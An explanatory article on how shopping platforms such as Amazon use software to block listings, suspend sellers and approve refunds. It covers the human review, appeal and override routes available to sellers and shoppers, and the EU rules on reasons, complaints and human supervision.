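# Human control and override of automated decisions on shopping platforms

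## Automated decisions on shopping platforms and the forms of human control

An online marketplace is a website where independent merchants sell to the public under the operator's rules. Large examples include Amazon and, in China, Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin. The biggest operators handle far more sellers, listings and orders than their staff could examine one by one, so they let software make many of the decisions. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, seller, listing, price or order without a person deciding the individual case. Many of these decisions have little effect, but some stop a merchant's income overnight. It then matters who can change the outcome, how quickly they can do so, and who pays while the case is open.

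### Where software decides

A small company that wants to sell a steel water bottle of its own design has to pass an identity check before it can list anything. According to Amazon's *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026), applicants there submit government identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address, and Amazon combines document-forgery detection and image matching with review by expert staff. Amazon continues to monitor approved accounts for links to sellers it has already identified as bad actors, and unusual activity can trigger a second verification.

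Before a listing goes live, Amazon's software checks its text, logos and images for possible trademark and copyright infringements. Amazon also scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day. In an undated overview of its uses of AI, Amazon says it runs tens of millions of image checks a week and flags listings for its safety and compliance experts "when necessary". The 2026 report also claims that Amazon's controls blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand owner had to find and report them. This figure is based on the listings that Amazon suspected and would count any lawful ones blocked by mistake as successes, so it does not measure accuracy.

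Once the bottle is on sale, software decides where it appears in search results and which shoppers see it as a recommendation. A product ranked low stays on sale, but few buyers may reach its page. Software may also set the price, using either the seller's own program or a tool that the platform supplies. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), a study of sponsored results in Amazon's search, lists earlier audits of the company's related-item recommendations and of algorithmic pricing in its store, but describes digital marketplaces as largely understudied.

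When a shopper tries to buy the bottle, fraud-screening software accepts or refuses the order. A wrong refusal hurts both the shopper and the seller, who may never learn of it. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* reports that these false positives keep rising while fraud has fallen for two years in a row. The article draws on Visa's survey of merchants, the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), and Visa has an interest in the message because it sells payment services to merchants. American Banker cites a finding by the research firm Javelin that 20% of consumers had a card payment declined over suspected fraud within a year, though the figure does not show how many of those payments were legitimate. If the shopper asks to pay in instalments, a lender's software may also decide immediately whether to grant the credit.

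For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people about what happens when a buyer claims that an item arrived damaged. Of these, 17 had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, including one who had worked for both. Chinese platforms approve some refund claims automatically, based on criteria such as the item's price and keywords in the buyer's messages. One platform worker said that "refund-only" claims, in which the buyer keeps the goods, went through more or less directly if they did not exceed 20 yuan. Merchants bear the losses from the refund-only policy and cannot opt out of it. The buyer's proof is typically a photograph, and anyone can now produce a convincing picture of damage with an image generator.

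Finally, a platform can suspend a seller's whole account. Amazon gives each seller an Account Health Rating, a score that falls with policy violations and recovers as the seller resolves them and fulfils orders. Amazon suspends a seller when the score drops below a threshold, or immediately for a single critical violation such as a confirmed counterfeit. If the software wrongly records an infringement against the bottle, the company may therefore lose both that listing and part of the score that its other listings depend on.

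### Four places where a person can enter

Suppose that image-matching software wrongly links the bottle's shape to another brand's registered design. The outcome depends on where in the process the platform has put a person.

In the first arrangement, the software only proposes the removal, and a reviewer has to approve it. This is called having a human in the loop, which means that a decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a "gate" because the process yields no decision without their contribution.

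The second arrangement is human oversight, in which software decides by default and a person, the "switch", watches and can step in. The difference between a gate and a switch can be a single setting in the reviewer's queue. The reviewer is a gate if the removal waits for a click on "approve", so the bottle stays on sale while the reviewer is at lunch. If the removal goes ahead after an hour unless someone objects, the reviewer is a switch, and the bottle is removed even if the reviewer is at lunch.

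For Baum and Laux, human control is live if the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A reviewer who goes through a day's proposed removals in one batch, before any of them happens, still exercises live control, only with a delay. An analyst who reads through last week's completed removals is doing what Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call systemic oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The analyst may get the software retrained, which helps later sellers but not the ones already affected.

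A person overrides software by replacing its output with a different decision. Who can do this depends on whose software it is. A platform employee who notices the bad match can put the bottle back on sale, but the seller cannot. The seller can, however, override the tools it uses to set its prices or draft its product descriptions.

An appeal is a request by the affected person or business for the platform to review its decision. The affected party has to start the appeal, normally after the loss has begun. The four forms of control apply to the bottle as follows.

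| Form of control | Who acts | When | Who bears the loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | A platform reviewer, on every proposed removal | Before the listing comes down | Nobody, since the bottle is lawful; had it been a counterfeit, buyers and the brand owner |
| Live oversight | A platform reviewer who chooses to step in | While the removal is pending | Nobody if the reviewer stops it; otherwise the seller |
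| Override | A platform employee who notices the error | Often after the listing has come down | The seller, until somebody notices |
| Appeal | The seller asks, a reviewer decides | After the listing has come down | The seller, until the platform answers |

The top row shows why a platform might not want to require a person's approval before every removal. The wait protects honest sellers, but it also keeps dangerous or fake products on sale, and someone has to pay the reviewers. Requiring approval for new listings can also hurt sellers, because they have to wait for a reviewer before their listings appear.

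When a buyer requests a refund, the platform pays by default and leaves the merchant to contest the decision. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that the platform might refund a buyer after a single exchange, sometimes without the merchant knowing. Another said it was very hard to recover the money once the case was closed, even if an inspection of the returned goods then found problems. A fruit seller who earns about one yuan on an order has little reason to spend an afternoon gathering evidence, so merchants may not use a right of appeal even when they have one.

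Appeals can also be slow. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies seller appeals on a large unnamed platform and describes one that went through three stages and took 107 days. Two of the three researchers work at Amazon. On the platform they studied, a first reviewer screens appeals and a second re-examines those the first rejected. The second reviewer often reached a different answer by doing more checking, such as consulting supplier databases or validating invoices, rather than by reasoning better about the same file. Reversed cases involved on average 144% more verification steps than the others. So a second reviewer who only looks at the same photograph of the bottle may well repeat the mistake, but checking the design register could end the dispute.

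### In the loop without oversight

Approval beforehand may not be the strongest of the four forms of control, even though nothing happens without the person. Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from being an overseer. A person is in the loop if no decision would come out without them, which is true even of a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every removal without looking. To count as an overseer in their sense, a person must be systematically prepared to monitor the process, and in a position to do so consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The clicking reviewer does not meet this standard. Someone who approves nothing, but watches with good information and a working stop button, may protect sellers better.

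They add that a person whom the process needs in order to run is part of it, which makes it harder for that person to keep a critical distance. European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many read as requiring a person in the loop, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. EU platform law also requires human supervision of complaints, and courts have had to consider when human involvement is meaningful, that is, when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

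*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out conditions for effective oversight that overlap with this list. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted reviewer lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The platform workers in the refund interviews describe how these conditions fail. One said that the system indicated a range of compensation, that staff paid within it, and that they lost their performance bonus if their response rate was low. Another could declare evidence invalid only after a supervisor agreed. A third had too many tickets to analyse any of them. Interviews with 29 people cannot show how common this is, but the complaints fit what Gaube and colleagues call the illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for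 preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Even a reviewer with time and authority may go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own check would have shown it to be wrong. If the reviewer's screen shows the two bottles side by side, with the matching curves in red and a score of 94%, the reviewer examines them with the software's conclusion already in view. For such cases, Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment by independent means. If not, the reviewer's judgment at least partly repeats the software's.

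The obvious remedies have a weak record. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that officials in many settings could already override the software, and that most evidence suggested no improvement in outcomes. Explanations of the software's output appeared to make people worse at spotting its mistakes. That review concerns public authorities and is five years old, and Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, with better results on certain tasks where the software offers several possible answers instead of one. Telling people to check everything also looks unpromising. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, a little under 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this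 ineffective and frustrating.

### Measuring whether the control works

Platforms and regulators use three rates when they discuss human control, and each measures something different. The error rate is the share of all automated decisions that are wrong, whether or not anyone appeals. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform changes, fully or in part. The override rate is the share of software outputs that the person in charge replaces.

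Suppose that software removes 10,000 listings in a month and that 500 of the removals are mistakes. The error rate for removals is 5%, though a full error rate would also count the counterfeits that the software missed. If 200 sellers appeal and the platform restores 100 listings, the reversal rate is 50%, and at least 400 lawful listings stay down. Suppose instead that the platform hides its appeal form, so that only 50 determined sellers with strong cases find it, and restores 45 listings. The reversal rate is now 90%, even though the software makes just as many mistakes and fewer sellers get their listings back. To measure the error rate, someone has to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested.

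Over about four weeks in early 2026, the second reviewers whom Du and colleagues studied reinstated sellers in 48 of 136 appeals (35%) that a first reviewer had rejected. This rate leaves out appeals that the first reviewer granted and sellers who never appealed, and 136 cases are too few to describe a platform.

Override rates are just as ambiguous. Amazon says that nearly 90% of the time, sellers accept the listing details its AI tools suggest with minimal or no edits, which implies that they reject or substantially rewrite roughly one in ten. Sellers may accept the suggestions because they are good, or because they are too busy to check them. Finding out which would require an independent check of the accepted suggestions.

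An effective control has to find the wrong decisions, correct them in time, and leave the right ones alone. For the bottle, someone has to look at evidence that the software did not use, and correct the error before the seller loses the season's sales and, as a result, its place in the search results. One merchant in the refund interviews said that once sales drop, the ranking drops too. The same reviewer must also avoid restoring counterfeits, which is in tension with finding the wrong decisions.

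*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures that conflict in a test where language models, rather than people, oversaw the work. When the overseers received a detailed record of how the work had been done, the share of flawed items they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct items they wrongly flagged rose from 39% to 60%. Over 1,000 items, half of them flawed, this comes to 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. The trade is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. Human reviewers may well miss errors and raise false alarms at different rates, but a platform that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will not measure the harm from false alarms.

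## Amazon sellers: suspension by software and the routes to a human

Independent sellers' share of units sold on Amazon has grown from about a third in 2010 to 62%, according to Marketplace Pulse figures in Black Enterprise's *As Amazon’s Marketplace Grows, Sellers Face New Compliance Challenges* (2026). Amazon can block a single listing or suspend a seller's account, which takes down all of that seller's listings. Most public descriptions of how this works come from people with a stake in it. The Black Enterprise article relies on Rosenbaum & Segall, a law firm that handles sellers' compliance problems, and sellers describe their own disputes on Amazon's forums, where readers usually get one side.

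### What triggers a block

Amazon's software scans listings for terms associated with regulated products. David Holmes, whose firm manages seller accounts, told Black Enterprise that calling clothing "anti-microbial" or "anti-bacterial" can quickly trigger a pesticide review. If the water-bottle company from the previous section describes its lining as anti-bacterial, it may have to answer questions about pesticides even though nobody has complained about the bottle.

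A complaint can also trigger a block. When a brand owner reports an item as counterfeit, Amazon often removes the listing until the accused seller proves that the product is genuine. Amazon prohibits false reports, but one can still cost the seller several days of sales before anyone discovers it, which gives dishonest competitors a reason to file them.

Amazon also blocks listings over late or cancelled orders. Sellers who ship their own orders have to deliver at least 90% of them on time. PPC Land's *Amazon narrows OTDR enforcement* explains that Amazon calculates this rate from parcels promised for delivery in a rolling 14-day window, which excludes the most recent seven days, and counts only tracked parcels with a valid delivery scan. Until February 2026, a seller who fell below 90% lost every listing that it shipped itself. Under Amazon's *Update to OTDR listing deactivation process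 as of February 28, 2026* (2026), Amazon deactivates only the listings that lowered the rate most. If the bottle company delivers 200 parcels in the window and 24 arrive late, its rate is 88%. If 15 of the late parcels contained the bottle, the company would probably lose that listing and keep the others.

*Amazon blocks the failing FBM offer, not the account, from August 31* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August Amazon also began switching off single offers over cancellations, late dispatch and order defects, such as refund claims and negative feedback. Amazon promises to send a warning email first and leaves the seller's overall Account Health score unchanged. In the forum reply with the most support, a seller argued that most products sell slowly, so one bad order might be enough to remove a listing. Another seller objected that Amazon was blaming the product for what might be the carrier's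 failure. That criticism seems fair, because removing the product does not make the carrier faster. The old rule was still harsher, since it put the whole account at risk.

### The notice, the evidence and the appeal

Amazon normally posts a warning on the seller's Account Health page, with the policy at issue and the next steps. But in *No Appeal Button Available*, a thread on Amazon's forums, a seller wrote that a listing had gone inactive without explanation, and that two support teams could not say why and had each referred the case to the other. Five days later, Amazon sent a notice about a trademark complaint and told the seller to use an "Appeal" button, but the seller could not find one.

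The seller then has to supply evidence. For a counterfeit complaint this usually means invoices showing where the stock came from, and for a safety question it means test reports or certificates. After an account suspension, Amazon commonly asks for a plan of action explaining what went wrong and how the seller will prevent a repeat, which leaves a seller who did nothing wrong with little to write.

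Appeal deadlines can be too short for sellers to get the required evidence. In *Urgent! Amazon only gives a two-day appeal period*, a seller posting as Seller_Jl0QHDp7ab1Ha said a product that passed Amazon's review in April failed in July because Amazon no longer accepted reports from laboratories it had not designated. Amazon allowed two days for a new report, but the laboratory said testing would take at least a month. If this is accurate, even a careful human reviewer could not have helped much within the deadline, because the required report did not exist yet.

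Holmes told Black Enterprise that Amazon takes at least 24 to 48 hours to respond to a seller's reply, so even a seller who answers immediately may be offline for two or three days. Account suspensions can last much longer. Section 3 of Amazon's Business Solutions Agreement, its contract with sellers, lets the company suspend an account that it associates with deceptive, illegal or high-risk activity. A suspected link to another account can trigger a suspension. These cases can take weeks or months and often need a lawyer, according to the article, though a law firm that takes such cases is not a neutral source on that point.

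### Sales, stock and money in the meantime

A blocked listing earns nothing, and the damage can continue after Amazon restores it. Netpeak's *What Happens When Amazon Suppresses Your Listing?*, a marketing agency's guide for pet brands, explains that the product ranks lower in search results, its advertising campaigns stall, and Amazon may skip deliveries to customers with subscriptions. Subscribers who then try a competitor may not come back.

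Sellers can also lose access to their stock, since many keep it in Amazon's warehouses and can't simply sell it elsewhere. A lithium battery manufacturer, replying to Amazon's *Seller Challenge launches for Account Health Assurance*, wrote that Amazon had rejected its safety certificates and ordered a recall, and that the company could not even request the return of its inventory. It said it no longer dared to hold large stocks for the peak season. Lithium batteries can catch fire, so Amazon has good reason to be strict about them, and the post alone does not show whether the certificates were adequate.

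Even without a suspension, Amazon holds payment for an order until seven days after delivery, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing*, so that customers have time to return goods or file claims. If the bottle company sells $2,000 worth of bottles a day and delivery takes three days, Amazon holds about $20,000 of its revenue at any time. In some suspensions, Amazon withholds funds until the review is over. The seller may then have to pay its suppliers and ship orders already placed without that money.

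### Who can reach a person

Amazon offers several routes to its staff, and they differ in who can use them and in what happens to sales during the review.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Sales during the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account Health Support, by phone | Professional sellers | Account health problems | Any block stays in place |
| Account Health Assurance | Professional sellers in the US and Canada with a high rating | A threatened account suspension | Continue if the seller responds within 72 hours |
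| Seller Challenge | Members of Account Health Assurance, after the standard appeals | Eligible decisions about listings | A blocked listing stays down |
| Process announced in September 2026 | May vary by account | Certain decisions about listings | Continue, according to Netpeak |

The phone line is the most widely available route. Any professional seller (one on Amazon's paid selling plan) can press "Call Me Now" on the Account Health page and speak to a specialist. At its 2025 sellers' conference, Amazon also extended to the EU a service called Connect with a Specialist, which gives sellers live help with listing problems, and said that users rated it 4.5 out of 5. The rating doesn't show whether specialists could reverse decisions themselves or had to pass cases to another team. At the 2026 conference in Seattle, Amazon offered a limited number of in-person, 30-minute appointments with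 its experts.

Account Health Assurance gives the strongest protection because it applies before the loss begins. Amazon promises not to suspend a member's account if the seller responds within 72 hours of being contacted and works with the company to fix the problem. This is close to what Baum and Laux call live control, since a person can step in before the suspension takes effect. To qualify, a seller must have an emergency phone number on file and keep an Account Health Rating of at least 250 for six months, with no more than 10 days below that level. However, Amazon's *Account Health Assurance* still allows the company to remove a seller from the programme and suspend the account immediately if it believes the seller has engaged in fraud or other harmful activity. The promise therefore doesn't cover sellers whom Amazon wrongly suspects of fraud, although they may need a conversation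 most.

The rating also favours businesses that sell a lot, because only orders from the past 180 days count towards it. A small or seasonal company can therefore score below 250 without breaking any rule, even though Amazon's *Account Health Rating* describes the score as a measure of deactivation risk. One seller complained on the forum of being stuck at 208 regardless of sales or corrections. Amazon lets existing members stay if their rating falls while they have no violations.

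Seller Challenge, which Netpeak dates to September 2025, adds another review for members who have used up the standard appeals. EcommerceBytes reported in October 2025 that Amazon had been rolling it out quietly. A member can ask for three reviews every 180 days, and Amazon says that "trained teams" aim to decide each one within 48 hours. The seller can add new documents, which matters because the second reviewers studied by Du and colleagues often changed a decision after checking more evidence. If the seller wins, Amazon reinstates the listing. If the seller loses, that challenge becomes available again only after six months.

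PPC Land's *Amazon introduces Seller Challenge feature for enforcement appeals* reports from Amazon's FAQ that sellers can use the feature only against decisions about listings and only once per decision, and that a listing that was down at the start stays down during the review. Amazon does not explain in the FAQ which teams review the challenges, what standards they apply or how often sellers win. One seller asked on the forum whether the specialists would be "real people". Another asked whether a seller who lost a challenge would get it back after winning a standard appeal. That question is reasonable, because a seller could otherwise lose one of its three reviews because of Amazon's mistake.

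Software errors can take away a seller's right to the human review needed to correct them. If the software wrongly records several violations, the seller's rating may fall below 250. The seller then has 10 days to clear any new violation or lose its membership in Account Health Assurance, along with access to any remaining challenges.

The newest process would remove the biggest drawback of Seller Challenge. According to Netpeak, Amazon announced at its September seller conference, Accelerate 2026, that it would warn sellers and give them a grace period before suppressing a listing, and that the listing would stay live during an appeal. Sellers would again get three challenges every 180 days. If this works as described, honest sellers will keep their income during an appeal, but buyers may go on receiving dangerous or fake products until a specialist reviews the case.

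These details come from Netpeak's description, not a published Amazon policy, so they call for some caution. Netpeak advises sellers to check the timing and eligibility in their own accounts, including whether they need Account Health Assurance. In one passage of its article, Netpeak says a seller who wins gets back funds, but in two others it says the seller gets back the challenge. Getting the challenge back fits better with how Seller Challenge already works. Netpeak also says that account suspensions still follow the standard appeal route.

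A grace period also helps only sellers who notice the warning in time. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes automated workflows that keep running while the seller is logged out and can monitor routine matters, including account health alerts. This might help a small company, but a warning sent by one Amazon program may then be processed by another before any person sees it.

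### A listing restored and an account suspended

Around the start of August 2026, a seller on Amazon's UK store posted a complaint titled "Victim Of Competitor Sabotage". Rijo (2026) describes the thread in *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*. The post and an Amazon forum moderator's reply are on public record, but the events that follow are the seller's own account, and nobody independent has confirmed them.

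The seller said that a competitor had targeted him for about two weeks because he charged less. A few buyer accounts placed orders, asked for refunds and left one-star ratings. They then claimed that his goods were counterfeit. He sent Amazon his invoices, and Amazon restored the listing a few days later. The same accounts placed more orders and cancelled them within hours, but could still leave one-star feedback, including comments that called him a scammer.

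Three days after restoring the listing, Amazon suspended his whole account, citing the same counterfeit reason. He uploaded the invoices again. Amazon then emailed him to confirm that he could sell the product, but his account stayed suspended, so he could not sell anything. Amazon told him to wait 72 hours for the suspension to end, and he posted about 48 hours into that wait. He had also sent Amazon's UK directors evidence linking the competitor to the buyers, but had received no reply.

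The moderator, who posts as Emet_Amazon, took the complaint seriously but had "almost zero ability" to help with problems involving buyers because of limited visibility. Emet_Amazon offered to raise the matter with the appropriate teams and asked for the original notice and the number of any earlier report of buyer abuse. The seller could reach a person, but that person had neither the authority to lift the suspension nor the information to judge whether the complaints were genuine.

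Amazon may still have had a good reason for the suspension. The moderator pointed out that invoices can prove a product is authentic, but that a brand may also require sellers to get written authorisation in advance. Rijo thinks this explains why the listing came back while the account did not, since the invoices would have answered only one of two objections. But if the missing document was an authorisation, it would be odd for Amazon to cite counterfeiting again. A simpler possibility is that Amazon had accepted the invoices and the account block was slow to clear, which would fit the 72-hour wait.

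None of the newer routes would clearly have helped him. As of March 2025, Account Health Assurance covered only the US and Canadian stores. Seller Challenge doesn't apply to account suspensions, and according to Netpeak, neither does the 2026 process. That left the standard appeal, in which a reviewer might accept the invoices for one listing without settling the case against the account. He ended by asking what would stop the competitor from doing it again. An appeal isn't designed to address that, because it covers the seller's conduct, and a different team handles the buyers.

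### Shoppers mistaken for bots

Amazon's software can also wrongly restrict customers. Thubron's *Amazon is blocking some users from seeing reviews* summarizes a Fast Company report on shoppers whom Amazon mistook for bots copying its reviews. They could see only eight reviews per product and could not sort or filter them. To lift the limit, they had to send Amazon a request, and its emailed reply could take as long as five business days.

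Fred Hall, a long-standing Prime subscriber, hit the limit in July while researching a dehumidifier. A support agent told him that he had violated Amazon's conditions on gathering user content. Hall said that he had used no AI browser or automation tools and had just read a lot of reviews. Amazon granted his appeal several days later but did not tell him what had caused the block, so he can't know how to avoid another. A second shopper, Sean Kaufman, got a $10 credit and a promise to escalate his case within 24 hours, and regained access five days later.

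A shopper who can't read reviews loses far less than a company that can't sell, but also gets much less guidance on how to reach a person. A seller gets a named policy, a list of documents and, in some cases, a deadline for Amazon's answer. Shoppers have no obvious document to send, since an invoice can't prove that somebody reads reviews by hand. Amazon has published no guidance for them, and it declined to say how many people were affected, what behaviour triggers the block or how it assesses appeals. It called the incidents isolated, but nobody outside the company can check that without a number, and shoppers who didn't notice they were seeing fewer reviews would not have appealed.

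### How common suspensions are, and why Amazon automates them

Amazon does not publish how many accounts it suspends, so outsiders rely on surveys. Black Enterprise cites two. Entresource surveyed more than 300 sellers, and 22% said that Amazon had suspended their account at least once. SmartScout, which makes market research software for Amazon sellers, surveyed 325 sellers, and 35% said the same.

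Even if both surveys had used random samples, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, because the usual 95% confidence intervals, about 17% to 27% for Entresource and 30% to 40% for SmartScout, would not overlap. The two firms probably reached different kinds of sellers or asked the question differently. Sellers who have had trouble may be keener to answer such a survey, which would raise the figures, but the surveys may also miss sellers whom Amazon permanently expelled, which would lower them. Neither figure separates wrongful suspensions from deserved ones. The figures suggest only that suspension is a familiar experience among the sellers who responded.

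Amazon justifies automation by arguing that fraud moves quickly and harms its customers. The company says that in 2024 it invested more than $1 billion in AI to protect customers and sellers from counterfeits and fraud, but its figures on what it blocks do not show how often its suspicions are right.

Some products sold on Amazon do endanger customers, however. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration sent Amazon a warning letter about products sold as supplements or foods that contained undeclared prescription drugs. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission found Amazon responsible for hazardous goods from independent sellers, including carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear. Few people would want a faulty carbon monoxide detector to stay on sale for a week while its seller prepares an appeal. A fraudulent seller could also use a grace period to sell its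 remaining stock.

This argument is strongest for dangerous products and suspected fraud, and much weaker for a wrong keyword or a missing form, where a few more days on sale would probably harm nobody. It also supports fast blocking more than slow review. Amazon can take down a suspicious listing within seconds and still give the seller a prompt decision from somebody who can see the whole file. Scott Needham, who runs SmartScout, told Black Enterprise that Amazon has an "A team" but that sellers' cases don't always reach it.

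### What EU law gives a blocked seller

Some of this protection is a legal right in the European Union. Regulation 2019/1150, often called the platform-to-business regulation, has applied since July 2020 and protects businesses established in the EU that sell to consumers there through an online platform. It covers a German company selling on Amazon's German store, but not a Chinese or American company selling on the same store. Britain carried the regulation into its own law when it left the EU.

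Article 4 requires a platform that restricts or suspends individual goods to give the seller its reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. If the platform terminates its whole service to the seller, it must give the reasons at least 30 days in advance. The reasons must refer to the specific facts and the contract term the platform relies on, and include the content of any third-party complaint. A five-day wait for news of a trademark complaint, like the one in the forum thread about the missing button, would be too long under this rule.

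The exceptions are wide. A platform can skip the 30 days if the law requires it to act sooner or if it can show that the seller repeatedly broke its terms, and for repeated breaches it does not have to give reasons either. An open-ended suspension of a whole account, like the one the UK seller described, fits neither rule exactly, because it affects more than individual goods but the platform may not regard it as a termination.

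The platform must also give the seller a chance to clarify the facts through its internal complaint system. Article 11 requires this system to be free, easy to access and reasonably quick, and the platform must answer each seller individually in plain language. It must also publish the number and main types of complaints, the average processing time and a summary of the outcomes. Small platforms are exempt. If the complaint fails, the seller can propose mediation with one of the mediators named in the platform's terms, and the platform must pay a reasonable share of the cost. The seller can also go to court.

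The regulation does not require a person to decide the complaint, so a platform could in principle meet Article 11 with software that gives prompt, clear and individual answers. The Digital Services Act, the EU's later and broader platform law, requires human supervision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Commission argued that newer laws, including the Digital Services Act, had largely superseded the regulation. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the repeal, and Amazon has to follow the regulation until they do. Under the Commission's text, the articles on suspensions and complaints would continue to apply until the end of 2032, because other EU laws refer to them. Sellers would lose other rights earlier, including the right to be offered mediation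 and to get 15 days' notice of changes to the platform's terms.

The two laws overlap only partly. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to give reasons when it acts because a user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. If Amazon blocks a listing over late deliveries, the listing's content may be fine, so the seller might not be able to rely on that law for reasons once Article 4 expires. A seller accused of offering counterfeits would still have a right to reasons, and could also demand that the platform not leave the complaint to software alone.

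## The EU complaint rule and what reversal rates show

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online services handle what their users post, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It covers marketplaces as well as social networks, because sellers post their listings. When a platform removes a listing, the seller has a right to reasons (Article 17), a free complaint to the platform (Article 20) and a second opinion from an outside body (Article 21). The largest platforms must also publish how many complaints they decide and how many of their own decisions they reverse. SHEIN, the fast-fashion marketplace, reversed its decision in more than nine in ten of the complaints it decided in late 2025. A platform with good software could report the same figure, so it does not show that SHEIN's software is nearly always wrong.

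### From the notice to an outside opinion

If a marketplace's software decides that a seller's bottle copies another company's registered design, the marketplace must send the seller a statement of reasons. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) sets out the minimum contents. The statement must include the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, the law or contract term that the listing broke and the ways to challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also include how long the restriction lasts, which countries it covers and how the platform used automation. The platform reveals who reported a listing only if this is strictly necessary. It often is necessary in intellectual property disputes, because a seller can't answer a design claim without knowing whose design it is.

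Software can write and send the statement. Platforms do not have to send one for spam and other deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, for removals under official orders that come with their own explanation, or when they have no way to contact the user. In Husovec's reading, a seller who receives no statement can still complain.

Husovec also reads the law as covering restrictions on a user's behaviour as well as on content. If courts agree, a seller whose listing Amazon blocks over late deliveries could claim these rights. He thinks traders can probably also bring disputes over hidden offers, deducted penalties and suspended accounts. The rights do not cover a shopper's dispute with a seller over a faulty kettle.

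Article 20, reprinted in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, gives the seller at least six months from the notice to complain electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle the complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner", but the article doesn't set a number of days or require the platform to put the bottle back on sale in the meantime. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give the seller a reasoned answer. Husovec infers from the duty to reverse that a platform may only disable a listing at first, and must keep the material until the complaint period ends.

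A brand owner who reports the bottle as a copy can also complain under Article 20 if the platform rejects the report. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to platforms with at least roughly 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, but under Article 17 even a tiny service that stores users' content has to give reasons.

A seller who loses can go to an out-of-court dispute body. National regulators certify these bodies for up to five years, after checking that they are independent, know the subject and don't pay their experts according to who wins. The seller chooses the body, can skip the internal complaint, and faces no deadline. The body can charge the seller no more than a nominal fee. If the seller wins, the platform must reimburse the fee and other reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, it pays its own costs unless the seller manifestly acted in bad faith.

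Husovec and Lenka Fiala proposed and tested this payment rule before the EU adopted it, so Husovec is assessing a mechanism he helped invent. They reasoned that platforms remove too much because they lose little from a wrongful removal, and that a small charge for each lost case would give platforms a reason to fix the process that led to it.

The platform doesn't have to obey the outside body, as SHEIN tells users on its *Digital Services Act* page. The European Commission had proposed binding decisions, but several governments, particularly Finland's, raised constitutional concerns that these would impede access to a judge. The final text requires platforms only to engage "in good faith". Husovec calls the decisions "systemically but not individually binding", because he thinks a platform that routinely ignored them without justification would break the law. In their commentary on the act,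 Kaleda, Loewenthal and Wilman take good faith to cover taking part and not the outcome. On that reading, a platform could take part in every case, lose, pay the fee and still keep the bottle off sale.

The outside body also has to apply the platform's own rules. This limits it a good deal, because 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their terms and conditions, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). A seller can argue that Amazon misapplied its rule on safety certificates, but will find it much harder to argue that the rule itself is bad.

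Sellers from outside Europe may gain most from the Digital Services Act, because the platform-to-business regulation excludes them. The act does not limit who can complain or go to an outside body in this way, though Husovec expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide how close a connection to Europe a complainant needs.

### Who has to look at a complaint

Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints, and forbids the platform to leave those decisions to software alone. The rule covers only decisions on complaints, so software can initially take down the bottle without human supervision.

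Supervision is also a looser word than review, since a person can supervise a process without checking every decision. The EU's Copyright Directive uses stricter wording, making decisions to block or remove uploads "subject to human review". Lawmakers could have used that phrase here if they had wanted a person to read every complaint about a listing. Griffin and Stallman argued in 2024 that the article calls for systematic oversight by knowledgeable staff, who improve the software and the platform's communication with users, rather than for large numbers of reviewers. Ortolani finds that the wording allows many arrangements, from ordinary qualified moderators to a court-like panel such as Meta's Oversight Board.

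The case for a stricter reading rests on the words "not solely on the basis of automated means", which would add very little if supervising the system as a whole were enough. Data protection regulators read "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation to mean that no human is involved in the decision, which suggests looking at each decision separately. The duty to give a reasoned answer also supports the stricter reading. Husovec expects, as a minimum, a proper response to the complainant's objections, and a seller who attaches an invoice has raised an objection that a person or a system has to read. The UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression has also urged platforms to make human review of moderation decisions possible.

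A reviewer who reads the bottle company's complaint, opens the design register and decides would satisfy any of these readings. A reviewer who approves the software's proposed answer within seconds is formally involved, but the software still effectively makes the decision if the reviewer never sees the evidence. The hardest case is a platform that lets software answer alone while a qualified team rechecks one complaint in a hundred and retrains the model. This is close to what Griffin and Stallman recommend, and over a year it might prevent more mistakes than hurried approvals would. But 99 out of 100 complainants would get an answer from software alone, which is hard to reconcile with the rule's text.

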